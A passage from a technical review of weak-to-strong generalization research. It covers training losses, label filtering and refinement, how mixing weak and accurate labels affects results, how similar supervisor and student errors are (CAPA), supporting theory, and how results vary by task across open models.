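The experiments used reward modelling, the task on which OpenAI's students did worst. The models were the four public sizes of GPT-2 and four Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. There were two datasets, one on harmlessness and one on helpfulness, each with 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons. With GPT-2, over three random seeds, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of model pair and dataset. Reverse cross-entropy, a related loss, matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of the 12. The Pythia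 results followed similar trends. On the harmlessness data, the confidence loss added a modest gain, and it worked better with reverse cross-entropy than with ordinary cross-entropy.

Reverse KL's gains are consistent, but every loss function was tested with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data. Reverse KL makes smaller updates when the student is confident, so some of its advantage may come from gentler training, which a lower learning rate or earlier stopping could also provide. The paper does not test this, but it does warn that reverse KL could amplify the errors of a very noisy supervisor.

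### Filtering the weak labels

To remove weak labels that might do more harm than good, Burns and colleagues tried training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached about 70% to 80%.

EleutherAI instead tried a "confidence window", which skips any example on which the student is already more confident than the supervisor typically is, so that weak labels can't overwrite answers the student is sure of. It also was not convincingly better than plain fine-tuning.

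The team then tried probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. It fitted two kinds of probe to the weak labels, using activations from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B before any fine-tuning. A nearest-neighbour probe predicts from the labels of the 50 examples with the most similar activations. A logistic regression probe uses a weighted sum of the activations to separate "yes" from "no". Both have little capacity to learn a supervisor's odd mistakes, so the team hoped they would rely on distinctions already prominent in the student.

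EleutherAI used the probes in three ways:

- to answer the test questions directly
- to drop the 10% of training examples on which the probe disagreed most with the weak label
- to write new labels for the student to train on.

All three methods did poorly compared with plain fine-tuning. They beat it on a few datasets but failed badly on many others, and a few PGRs were so low that the team cut them off its graph. Using other layers, larger neighbourhoods or different penalties on the logistic regression did not clearly help.

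*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports better results with a more elaborate filter. The researchers train the student to predict whether it can answer a given question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The study also reruns several earlier methods with the same models, providing an independent test of them. The table shows each method's gain or loss in accuracy, in points, compared with plain fine-tuning, with Qwen-14B as the student.

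| Method | GPT-2 supervisor: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B supervisor: SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | +4.3 | −3.7 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| Reverse KL | +0.6 | +0.4 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Selective method | +5.4 | +2.8 | +3.1 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The confidence loss again helps in most cases but sometimes does harm. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the student trained with the confidence loss scored 62.2%, below its GPT-2 supervisor's 64.9%. Reverse KL was ahead in all six cases, but by small margins. The study gives no error bars, and a single SciQ score at this level has a standard error of about one point.

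The baseline is also weaker than it could be. All the methods ran on OpenAI's released code with its default settings, which don't use the early stopping that raised PGR by about five points in OpenAI's own runs. Given the performance gaps in this study, five points of PGR would be between 0.5 and 1.4 points of accuracy, about as much as several of the gains from reverse KL.

The selective method's gains are larger, but unlike in the other methods, the student also trains on correct labels from ARC, a separate set of science questions, to learn when it knows an answer. One variant kept this extra training but did not use it to select labels. With the Qwen-1.8B supervisor, that variant beat plain fine-tuning by 1.9 points on SciQ, 1.7 on BoolQ and 0.9 on CosmosQA. On SciQ and BoolQ, most of the selective method's 2.5-point gain might therefore come from the extra training on correct answers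 rather than from better choices between labels.

The filter also depends on the student judging its own knowledge on unfamiliar material. After training on ARC, the student's AUC at predicting whether it would answer correctly was 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. It fell to 0.64 on Winogrande, a harder commonsense test, and to 0.48 on grade-school maths, slightly worse than guessing. The paper describes this as a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties. But a supervisor most needs to know whether to trust the student on hard problems, and the filter gave no information on the maths problems.

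After its own attempts to improve the result failed, EleutherAI suggested that plain fine-tuning may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. That may be true for its pair of models, but it looks unlikely for Qwen-14B. On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, plain fine-tuning reached 66% and the ceiling was 90%. The ceiling model may have learned some of the difference from its correct labels, but it trained on at most 10,000 examples, which is probably too few to explain the whole gap.

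### Retraining on better labels

A student that outperforms its supervisor can supply better labels than the supervisor did. EleutherAI used the student to relabel its own training set, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. Even if the fresh copy learned those labels perfectly, errors included, it should do no worse than the first student, and it might overfit less. Performance did not consistently improve over two rounds.

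In OpenAI's version of the idea, bootstrapping, the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest student. Burns and colleagues tested it on chess, with two intermediate models and a new set of 50,000 puzzles for each step. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off with plain fine-tuning.

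An invented example shows why small steps can help. Suppose a supervisor scores 20%, and the ceilings for three successively larger models are 40%, 60% and 80%. If each model is trained by the one before it and recovers 40% of the gap between its supervisor and its ceiling, the first student scores 28%, the second about 41% and the third about 56%. That is a PGR of 0.61 between the original supervisor and the largest model. If the original supervisor trains the largest model directly and only 10% of the gap is recovered, that model scores 26%.

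Bootstrapping through a chain of intermediate model sizes has no advantage if a single jump recovers as much performance. On the language tasks, performance gap recovered (PGR) did not shrink as the gap between the weak and strong models widened, and bootstrapping helped only slightly in preliminary experiments. It did not help on reward modelling. EleutherAI's retraining is the closest equivalent on open models, but every model in its chain was the same size, so it didn't test whether intermediate sizes help.

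Both versions replace labels without checking whether the new ones are better. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, had the weak supervisor compare old and new. They worked on tasks where the model has to write an answer, such as a maths solution or a database query, rather than classify one. Each round of their method has five steps:

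1. Split the training set in half and train one strong model on each half.
2. Have each model write answers for the half it did not train on, so that it isn't repeating answers it has memorised.
3. Ask the weak supervisor to choose between the existing answer and the new one.
4. Replace existing answers where the supervisor prefers the new one, up to 15% of the dataset, starting with the choices it is most confident about.
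5. Train a new strong model from scratch on the revised data.

A supervisor can improve the results even if it is not very good at comparing answers. If the old and new answers disagree on 100 problems and each is right on 50, a supervisor that picks correctly 60% of the time accepts 30 good replacements and 20 bad ones, a net gain of 10 correct answers.

The researchers compared this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains a model on comparisons between pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. DPO penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. When the comparisons came from a weak supervisor, a light penalty let the model learn the supervisor's errors. A heavy penalty prevented this but also blocked the large changes needed to undo mistakes from the earlier training.

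Ye and colleagues tested both methods in four settings. On grade-school maths, Gemma 2B supervised Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B supervised Llama 3 70B. Gemma 2B also supervised Mistral 7B on following instructions safely and supervised Llama 3 70B on database queries. Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings. DPO added little or nothing to the initial training and sometimes made the model worse.

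This baseline was tuned more than most. The researchers tried several penalty strengths, and kept only the most confident 15% of comparisons after finding that this raised the 7B model's maths accuracy from 32% to 36% after one round. But they tested only DPO, and other forms of RLHF might work better with weak comparisons.

The comparisons were essential, since performance fell when the researchers swapped in new answers without asking the supervisor. This agrees with EleutherAI's experiments, which found no gain from relabelling alone, though they used different tasks and models.

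They also ran the experiment with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 responses to everyday instructions, and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, label refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 more than DPO did, as scored by GPT-4o. More than 20% of the time, workers chose the model's answer over a human one with at least moderate confidence. In one case, a worker had described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation. However, the task was within the workers' abilities, and the results looked most like the simulations with bad demonstrations and reliable comparisons. The study is therefore weaker evidence about people who can't tell which answer is better.

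Systematically wrong labels are hard for any kind of refinement to correct, because of the limit described in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. In the simulations of Ye and colleagues, the same small base model wrote the first answers and judged the replacements. If it tends to prefer the mistakes it would make itself, more rounds of comparison will leave those mistakes in the data.

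### Generative fine-tuning

Generative fine-tuning takes place before the student sees any weak labels. For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of all the candidate responses, good and bad, ignoring which ones people preferred. This was meant to make the features that distinguish good responses from bad ones more prominent inside the model, so that fewer and worse labels would be enough to bring them out.

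The extra step raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, from roughly 10%. The ceiling model went through the same step, so this gain accounts for the step's benefit to models trained on correct labels. Combining the step with the cheating form of early stopping, which uses the correct answers, brought PGR to about 30% to 40%.

Some of the responses came from people or from stronger models, so the student may have learned what a good response looks like just by reading them. Burns and colleagues suggested repeating the experiment with responses from weaker models only. Yao and colleagues' experiments on public comparison data would be a natural place to try this, but they didn't include the extra step.

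### A few accurate labels among many weak ones

The methods so far mostly use only weak labels. In practice, a developer can often get a small number of accurate labels by paying experts to take their time. Mallen and Belrose studied how to divide a fixed budget between weak and accurate labels. They priced an accurate label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents, in an invented currency because real expert labels can cost far more. They used Qwen1.5 0.5B to produce the weak labels, then trained Llama 3 8B first on those and then on the accurate ones.

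| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak | Best accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a very small budget, buying only accurate labels worked best on a large one, and a mixture worked best in between. A budget of $257 bought roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 accurate ones. Most of the training used the weak labels, until they brought little further improvement, and the accurate labels then improved the result. The results are averages over three datasets, and each is the best that any mixture achieved within the budget, so they are probably slightly too high.

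Two cheap additions helped at some budgets. Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt during fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to five points, and the quality of those two labels made little difference. Training the student on the weak labels first, then using the accurate labels for the examples it was least sure about, added about two points at $257 and nothing at most other budgets. The second method requires the experts to wait until the student has finished training on the weak labels.

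OpenAI's researchers had seen a related effect when they used correct labels to fit a simple linear classifier to the student's final activations. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy on the untouched model and 78% after the student was fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. Training on weak labels had evidently organised the student's knowledge so that a classifier fitted with correct labels could use it more easily.

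Larger students need fewer accurate labels. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, training on 256 or 1,024 accurate examples did not reliably bring out what Llama 3 8B knew, but it brought out most of what Llama 3 70B knew. GPT-4o mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts, though differences in how that service trains models may explain some of this. Pretraining text also covers these tasks well, so the figures probably understate how many accurate labels a developer would need for work that nobody has written about.

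Accurate labels are also needed to check whether a training method works, which leaves fewer for training. Most of the methods above help on some datasets and hurt on others, and weak labels aren't enough to tell which. EleutherAI concluded from its own mixed results that people supervising a superhuman model would need a validation set more reliable than ordinary human judgement. Without one, they could not tell whether the confidence loss, for example, had made their model better or worse.

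## How the result depends on the pair of models

Researchers usually describe a weak-to-strong pair by the sizes of its two models, but size doesn't show whether the models make the same mistakes. Two supervisors can each answer 70% of the questions correctly and fail on quite different ones, and a student can learn the most from a supervisor that is right where the student is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* tests this idea on 12 pairs of open models and finds that students gain more when their mistakes differ from the supervisor's.

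### What two models cover between them

Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the student would get 60 right before seeing any weak labels. If the student's 60 correct answers all lie within the supervisor's 70, there are only 70 questions that at least one model gets right. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the questions, so at least one is right on 88.

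The student may not be able to benefit from the extra 18 questions. If the two models' errors are independent, they disagree on 46 questions, of which the supervisor is right on 28 and the student on 18. A student that copies every label scores 70. To score 88, it would have to accept the label on exactly those 28 questions and keep its own answer on the other 18. To beat its supervisor at all, it must be right on more than 28 of the 46.

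The raw rate of agreement is a poor measure of how alike two models are, because accurate models agree often just by being right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models with 90% accuracy agree 82% of the time, while two at 50% agree half the time. Error consistency, an older measure from research on image recognition, corrects for this:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

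Expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, which is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). It is 0.54 in the example above. If the supervisor also answers correctly every question the student does, the models agree on 90 questions and error consistency is 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78. If their errors are independent, error consistency is 0.

Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) has the same form but uses the models' probabilities, so answers of 0.49 and 0.51 count as nearly identical rather than as opposites. If the models give "yes" probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

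observed agreement = average over questions of *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

This is the chance that answers drawn at random from the two models' probabilities would match. The expected agreement uses the average probability that each model gives to the correct answer, *m*₁ and *m*₂:

expected agreement = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

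For questions with more than two options, the last term of the expected agreement is smaller, because two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would, and higher values mean their mistakes overlap more.

However, a low CAPA may mean that the models know different things, or only that the student has not yet settled on any answers. A student that gives every answer a probability of 0.5 has a CAPA of exactly 0 with any supervisor, although it knows nothing that the supervisor doesn't.

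### Twelve pairs and fifteen tasks

The four supervisors were Google's Gemma 2 2B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B and Microsoft's Phi-2. The three students were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. (The paper's model list has Llama 3.2 1B instead of 3B, but its detailed results are for the 3B model.) Each student learned from each supervisor on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, for a total of 180 runs. The researchers used EleutherAI's code and largely kept its training settings, including the confidence loss. Each task had up to 10,000 training examples, split evenly between supervisor and student, and up to 5,000 test examples.

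The researchers found each student's starting accuracy by training a small classifier on top of the pretrained model. Before any weak-to-strong training, they computed CAPA between this starting student and the fine-tuned supervisor on validation data. They measured the outcome as the student's gain in accuracy over its starting point, not as PGR.

These are the average accuracies over all 180 runs:

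| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training on weak labels | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model, trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Supervisor and ceiling model combined | 89.2% |

The averages give a PGR of about 0.46, close to OpenAI's headline figure of about half, though these models are much closer in size.

Across the runs, the correlation between CAPA and the student's gain was −0.85. Part of this correlation comes from students catching up with their supervisors, which accounts for 4.1 points of the average 7.4-point gain. A student that starts far behind has both more to gain and less in common with its supervisor. When the researchers controlled for the accuracy gap between the two models, the correlation weakened to −0.35. CAPA accounts for about 72% of the variance in gain before this correction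 and about 12% of the remaining variance after it.

The researchers report the smaller correlation as significant, with *p* below 0.01, but the 180 runs aren't independent. CAPA depends mostly on the task and varies little from pair to pair. If the data behave more like 15 observations than 180, a partial correlation of −0.35 has a *p*-value of about 0.2. The result is therefore better evidence about which tasks a pair will do well on than about which supervisor to choose for a given student. The researchers note that they have shown correlation, not causation. To show causation, they would need a way to make one model less similar to another without making it less capable.

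They also ran three weaker supervisors, SmolLM 1.7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, which were worse at the tasks than the students were before training. They dropped these supervisors because some students ended up less accurate than they had started. EleutherAI's positive results with a half-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor are consistent with this, because PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with its own starting point. A student that starts at 80%, learns from a supervisor at 70% and finishes at 76% has beaten its supervisor even though its accuracy fell by four points.

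Leaving out supervisors that the student outperforms before training makes the average gain larger than a replicator should expect. The excluded runs also most resemble the supervision of a superhuman model, because the student is already ahead of its supervisor. They are a reason to use methods that draw on the answers the student gives before training.

### Whether the usual ceiling is too low

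The researchers argue that a student could do better than the ceiling model, because the supervisor is right about some questions that the ceiling model gets wrong. They divided the test questions into four groups by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model were right. When only the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time. This fits the original explanation that weak labels bring out what the student learned in pretraining. When only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which the researchers attribute to knowledge it picked up from the supervisor.

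Judging from the average accuracies, only the supervisor was right on about 3% of the questions, and only the ceiling model on about 10%. Knowledge from the supervisor therefore added roughly one point to the student's accuracy, and knowledge from pretraining added roughly seven. On the training questions, whose labels the student had seen, it was right 59% of the time when only the supervisor was right and 56% when only the ceiling model was. Much of what the student learned from the supervisor did not carry over to new questions.

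The combined score of 89.2% counts a question as correct if either model gets it right. A student could reach it only with a way to tell which model to believe each time they disagree. Any disagreement between the models also raises the score, whatever its cause. The researchers found that training the same model on a different random half of the data changed 10% to 11% of its predictions. Suppose two copies of the ceiling model each score 86.3% and disagree on 11% of the questions. One of them must be right each time they disagree, so together they cover 86.3% + 5.5% = 91.8%, more than the ceiling model covers with the supervisor. A second copy adds no distinct knowledge, so the 2.9 points that the supervisor adds are weak evidence that the true ceiling is higher.

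### Why disagreement can mean improvement

CAPA measures how much two models differ before training. A line of theory concerns the disagreement that remains afterwards. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that the student's error lies within a certain distance of the supervisor's:

supervisor error − *C*√*D* ≤ student error ≤ supervisor error + *C*√*D*

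Here *D* is the KL divergence between the weak labels and the student's predictions, and *C* is a constant. If the student matches its supervisor exactly, *D* is 0 and the two errors are equal, so the student can improve on the supervisor only by disagreeing with it. But training on weak labels works by reducing *D*. Under the formula, the student can also end up worse than its supervisor, since disagreement can go in either direction.

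The same paper also proves a version of the guarantee behind reverse KL, that the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor. It extends a result that Moses Charikar and colleagues proved for squared error in 2024. The squared-error version has a simple geometric proof. Treat each model as a point, and let the squared distance between two points be the disagreement between the models. Assume that the points the student can reach form a convex region, meaning one without dents or holes, and that the truth lies inside it. Training moves the student to the reachable point closest to the supervisor. From there, the lines to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras's theorem:

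student error ≤ supervisor error − disagreement

If the supervisor's squared error is 0.20 and the trained student is at a squared distance of 0.05 from the supervisor, the student's squared error is at most 0.15. The student improves because it cannot fully reproduce the supervisor's mistakes. If it could, the distance between them and the guaranteed gain would both be zero.

Convexity holds if only the student's last layer changes, as in the proof for reverse KL. Ordinary fine-tuning changes much more of the student, which gives it more freedom to copy the weak model's mistakes. A further theorem does not require the truth to lie inside the convex region, but it adds error terms that shrink as the student's features improve and the number of weak labels grows.

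The researchers tested the bounds on error again with small GPT-2 and Pythia models, using comparisons of harmless and harmful responses. Better supervisors produced better students, and longer training lowered the students' accuracy towards their supervisor's. The accuracy of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, fell below the smallest GPT-2's 91%. These results agree with the direction of the bounds but don't test their size, because the constant *C* is unspecified.

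A companion theorem and the same experiments deal with calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A student that closely imitates its supervisor inherits the supervisor's miscalibration. Larger students also tended to be worse calibrated, which could matter for methods that trust a student when it is confident.

The guarantee of improvement is the most attractive theorem in this line of work but also the least tested, because it has been tested only on synthetic data, without language models. The experiments compared small artificial supervisors and students on 100 tasks, using data generated by a random 16-layer network. The students' gains roughly equaled their disagreement with the supervisors, as the theorem suggests.

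### What the student brings from pretraining

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) uses simple theoretical models to analyse three possible sources of the student's advantage, and checks the results with simulations rather than language models.

Two of the sources of the student's gain involve regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model from fitting noise in its training data. In linear regression, a supervisor with too small a penalty learns some noise, and a student with a suitable penalty can remove part of it without knowing more than the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above its best value, a student with the same kind of penalty can't outperform it. A student can still beat a perfectly tuned supervisor if the student's penalty suits the structure of the task better, which Moniri and Hassani suggest could result from better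 pretraining.

In a replication, a badly trained supervisor could create a gain by itself. A student that beats an overfitted supervisor may only be smoothing out the supervisor's noise, in which case its lead over a better-trained supervisor would be smaller.

Moniri and Hassani's account is closer to OpenAI's explanation. They consider a task with an easy part, specific to the task, and a hard part that many tasks share. The supervisor learns only the easy part. The student learns that part from the supervisor's labels and keeps the hard part from its own pretraining. The analysis covers a single training step in a two-layer network.

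*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) models a task as finding one direction in a high-dimensional space. A student that starts in a random direction fails even with correct labels, because noise swamps the faint initial signal. Pretraining starts the student near the right direction. Training on weak labels then moves it closer, until it stalls at a level determined by the supervisor's errors.

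The proof assumes that the pretraining data have one dominant direction, that this direction suits the task, and that the supervisor's bias is small enough. It models pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. For three example networks, the proof guarantees success only if the student starts within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the truth, depending on the network. In simulations, students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away.

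The researchers also looked for this pattern in real models. They took 154 checkpoints saved during the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and trained each on labels from a one-billion-parameter model in the same family. They used two reward-modelling datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Early checkpoints did worse than their supervisor, but later ones overtook it before their scores levelled off and fluctuated.

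This is useful evidence because architecture and training data stay the same within each series while the amount of pretraining changes. But almost any theory predicts that a student very early in pretraining will do worse than a fully pretrained supervisor, and will eventually overtake it if it learns enough. The researchers also found that the accuracy of a linear probe closely predicted weak-to-strong performance, with an *R*² of about 0.90 for Pythia on the harmlessness data. This is less surprising than it looks because the students were also linear classifiers on frozen models. The main difference was that the probe was trained on correct labels and the student on the weak supervisor's labels.

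The paper describes pretraining as essential but acknowledges theoretical work in which students beat their supervisors without it. Its claim is best read as being about language models, where a student without pretraining would know nothing about the task.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead ask how training on weak labels can bring out one ability without damaging the others. Their student is a two-layer network whose neurons are already grouped by task. Pretraining has given each group a small subspace that contains the right direction for its task, but not the direction itself. The supervisor specialises in a single task. The student generates its own inputs, mostly from that task's subspace, and learns from a transformed version of the supervisor's scores.

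Awano and Suzuki prove that the relevant neurons learn the right direction, and that the number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the subspace rather than of the whole space. The other neurons keep their pretrained directions if there are enough of them for each of the other tasks. In a simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 after 10,000 steps, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary fine-tuning on accurate labels had not finished learning the target task after 20 million steps, and had moved neurons from the other task towards the target.

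The supervisor's error limits the alignment that the theorem guarantees. In this theory, the student surpasses its supervisor by keeping abilities that the supervisor never had. It doesn't surpass the supervisor on the target task, where PGR measures performance. The analysis also leaves out the network's second layer, so it doesn't show that the student's final scores are accurate. All the experiments used synthetic data.

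### Same family or different families

If models from one developer share training data and methods, a small Qwen model might make the same mistakes as a large one and so teach it less. The 12 pairs allow a rough check of this because three supervisors (Gemma, Qwen and Llama) each had a student from their own family and two from other families. The same models therefore appear in both same-family and cross-family pairs.

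Students were right about equally often whether or not they came from the same model family as their supervisor. When only the ceiling model was right, same-family students were right 72.6% of the time, against 72.8% for the other pairs. When only the supervisor was right, same-family students were right 41.3% of the time, against 40.7%. These figures are averages of the results for individual pairs, and they describe how students treat their supervisors' labels rather than how much of the performance gap they recover. They fit the finding that CAPA varies little between pairs on the same task.

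The choice of student mattered more. The next table shows how often each student was right, averaged over all four supervisors.

| Student | When only the ceiling model was right | When only the supervisor was right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.8% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 38.1% |

Gemma followed its supervisors most, both when they were right and when they were wrong, while Qwen relied more on what it had learned before. A remedy for copying, such as the confidence loss, could therefore help one student more than another of the same size. The supervisor mattered too, since all three students followed Phi-2 more than they followed any other supervisor when it alone was right.

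The effect of family resemblance is clearer when one model judges another's answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Across all the judges, higher CAPA went with higher marks, and the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the accuracy of the model being judged. A supervisor that judges answers, rather than supplying labels, may therefore be too lenient towards a student that shares its mistakes.

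Instruction tuning, which teaches a base model to follow requests, is another possible source of shared mistakes. The same study compared 130 open models on two hard benchmarks and found that the errors of similarly accurate models overlap more as the models become more capable. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. The study compared only models from different developers, to avoid counting models derived from each other. Because it also compared only models of similar accuracy, the trend doesn't directly show that a weak supervisor and a much stronger student will make more similar errors.

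Weak-to-strong results with instruction-tuned supervisors are hard to interpret because the experiments can differ from other replications in more than the supervisor. For example, plain fine-tuning did poorly with Llama 3 8B Instruct as the supervisor, but that run also used a larger student than most replications and a task that required written solutions, so the poor result may have had nothing to do with instruction tuning.

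General findings are more likely than specific ones to transfer from Qwen to Llama, Gemma or Pythia. The basic effect has appeared with students from all of these families, and the link between CAPA and gain had the same direction in all 12 pairs. The size of the gain and the value of a particular training method are less likely to transfer, because the three students responded so differently to the same labels. A replicator who wants to claim more than the basic effect needs at least two student families.

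### The missing series of open models

OpenAI could vary pretraining compute by a factor of about ten million while holding much else constant. Under EleutherAI's assumption about how compute grows with model size, an open model series would need parameter counts that differ by a factor of about 3,200 to cover the same range, for example from 70 million to more than 220 billion.

No open series used in these replications covers nearly as wide a range of compute. Pythia is the best controlled because its models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on the same amount of the same data. Compute therefore grows only in proportion to size, by a factor of roughly 170, and even the largest models are weak by current standards. Qwen2.5 has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and would span a factor of about 20,000 in compute on EleutherAI's assumption. Llama 3.1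 reaches 405 billion parameters but has only three sizes.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that weights are enough to measure what a model does and compare it with others, but that researchers may also need the training data, code and checkpoints to explain a difference between models. They name Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open models because their developers release all of these. If a student from a less open series recovers more of the performance gap than a smaller student from the same series, the cause could be its size or a change in data or training recipe that outsiders can't see.

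The shortage of sizes within a single model family makes it hard to test OpenAI's claim that larger students recover more. Mixing families to get more sizes makes the problem worse, since the Gemma, Llama and Qwen students differed noticeably even when all had seven to nine billion parameters. Michaelov and colleagues also note the value of training the same model several times with different random seeds. With only one model at each size, a researcher can't separate the effect of size from random variation between pretraining runs.

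Checkpoints partly make up for the shortage of model sizes. The 2026 pretraining study used 471 checkpoints, a much longer series than any set of sizes could provide, with a known history and the same data throughout. Checkpoints can show how the result changes as a student learns more, but not how it would change with a larger network. Researchers could also vary the supervisor's checkpoint to widen or narrow the gap between supervisor and student within a single model family, but this would require many more fine-tuning runs.

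## How the result depends on the task

In the study of 12 model pairs, the overlap between a supervisor's mistakes and a student's depended mostly on the task and little on the choice of models. The performance gap recovered (PGR) also varies widely by task. With the same two models and training code, a student can recover nearly half of the gap on one dataset and almost none of it on another. On images unlike the ones its supervisor trained on, a student can end up worse than the supervisor.

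### Yes-or-no language benchmarks

Nearly every replication uses yes-or-no language tasks built from existing datasets. For example, one SciQ item pairs the question of what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain with the proposed answer "acid snow", which the model should reject.

The yes-or-no format lets researchers run very different datasets through the same code. It also makes supervision easier, because the supervisor only has to recognise a good answer, which is usually easier than producing one. If the student disagrees with a label, only one other answer is possible. The student learns much less about the right answer when a supervisor writes out a wrong solution to a maths problem.

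Yes-or-no scores can also make a model look better than it is. A model that judges 80% of items correctly, with independent errors, would accept the right answer and reject all three wrong ones on only 41% of the original four-option questions (0.8⁴).

The results vary a lot even within one study. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used Qwen-14B as the student on three datasets, with two different supervisors. These are the accuracies with plain fine-tuning:

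| Supervisor | Dataset | Supervisor's score | Student's score | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 45% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 18% |

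With GPT-2 as the supervisor, the gaps are between 22 and 29 points, so an error of one point in the student's score changes PGR by only about four points. Noise can't explain the difference between a PGR of 46% and one of 4%. The datasets also rank in the same order with both supervisors, which suggests that the difference comes from the task.

On BoolQ, a method's value can also depend on the supervisor. With GPT-2's labels, the student trained with the confidence loss did worse than its supervisor. With Qwen-1.8B's better labels, the confidence loss beat plain fine-tuning. Two other modified losses followed the same pattern. A student that starts out unsure about a task may need decent labels before its own predictions are reliable, but the study doesn't test this.

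### Preference comparisons and reward models

On reward modelling, OpenAI's students recovered only about 10% of the gap. Replications with public preference data also show that students can beat their supervisors at this task, but they provide little evidence about whether the gain is as small as OpenAI found.

In the 2026 checkpoint study by Yao and colleagues, Pythia-6.9B did not beat its supervisor on public helpfulness comparisons until after roughly the first 15 checkpoints. The curves average five random seeds, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But the main comparison is between student and supervisor, which shows whether the student did better but not how much of the performance gap it closed.

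The harmlessness data may also be too easy. In earlier experiments, even the smallest GPT-2 reached 91% accuracy on comparisons of harmless and harmful responses, so a stronger model could add at most nine percentage points. This accuracy also suggests that shallow cues, such as whether a response refuses the request, are enough for most of the comparisons. OpenAI's private comparisons were probably harder.

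*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* tested response generation as well as preference prediction. Qwen2.5 0.5B labelled which of two responses was better, and the researchers used those labels to train Qwen2.5 7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The score is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's responses over alternatives.

| Supervisor learned from | Student trained and tested on | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
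|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 23% |
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | 59.8% | 61.4% | 67.0% | 22% |
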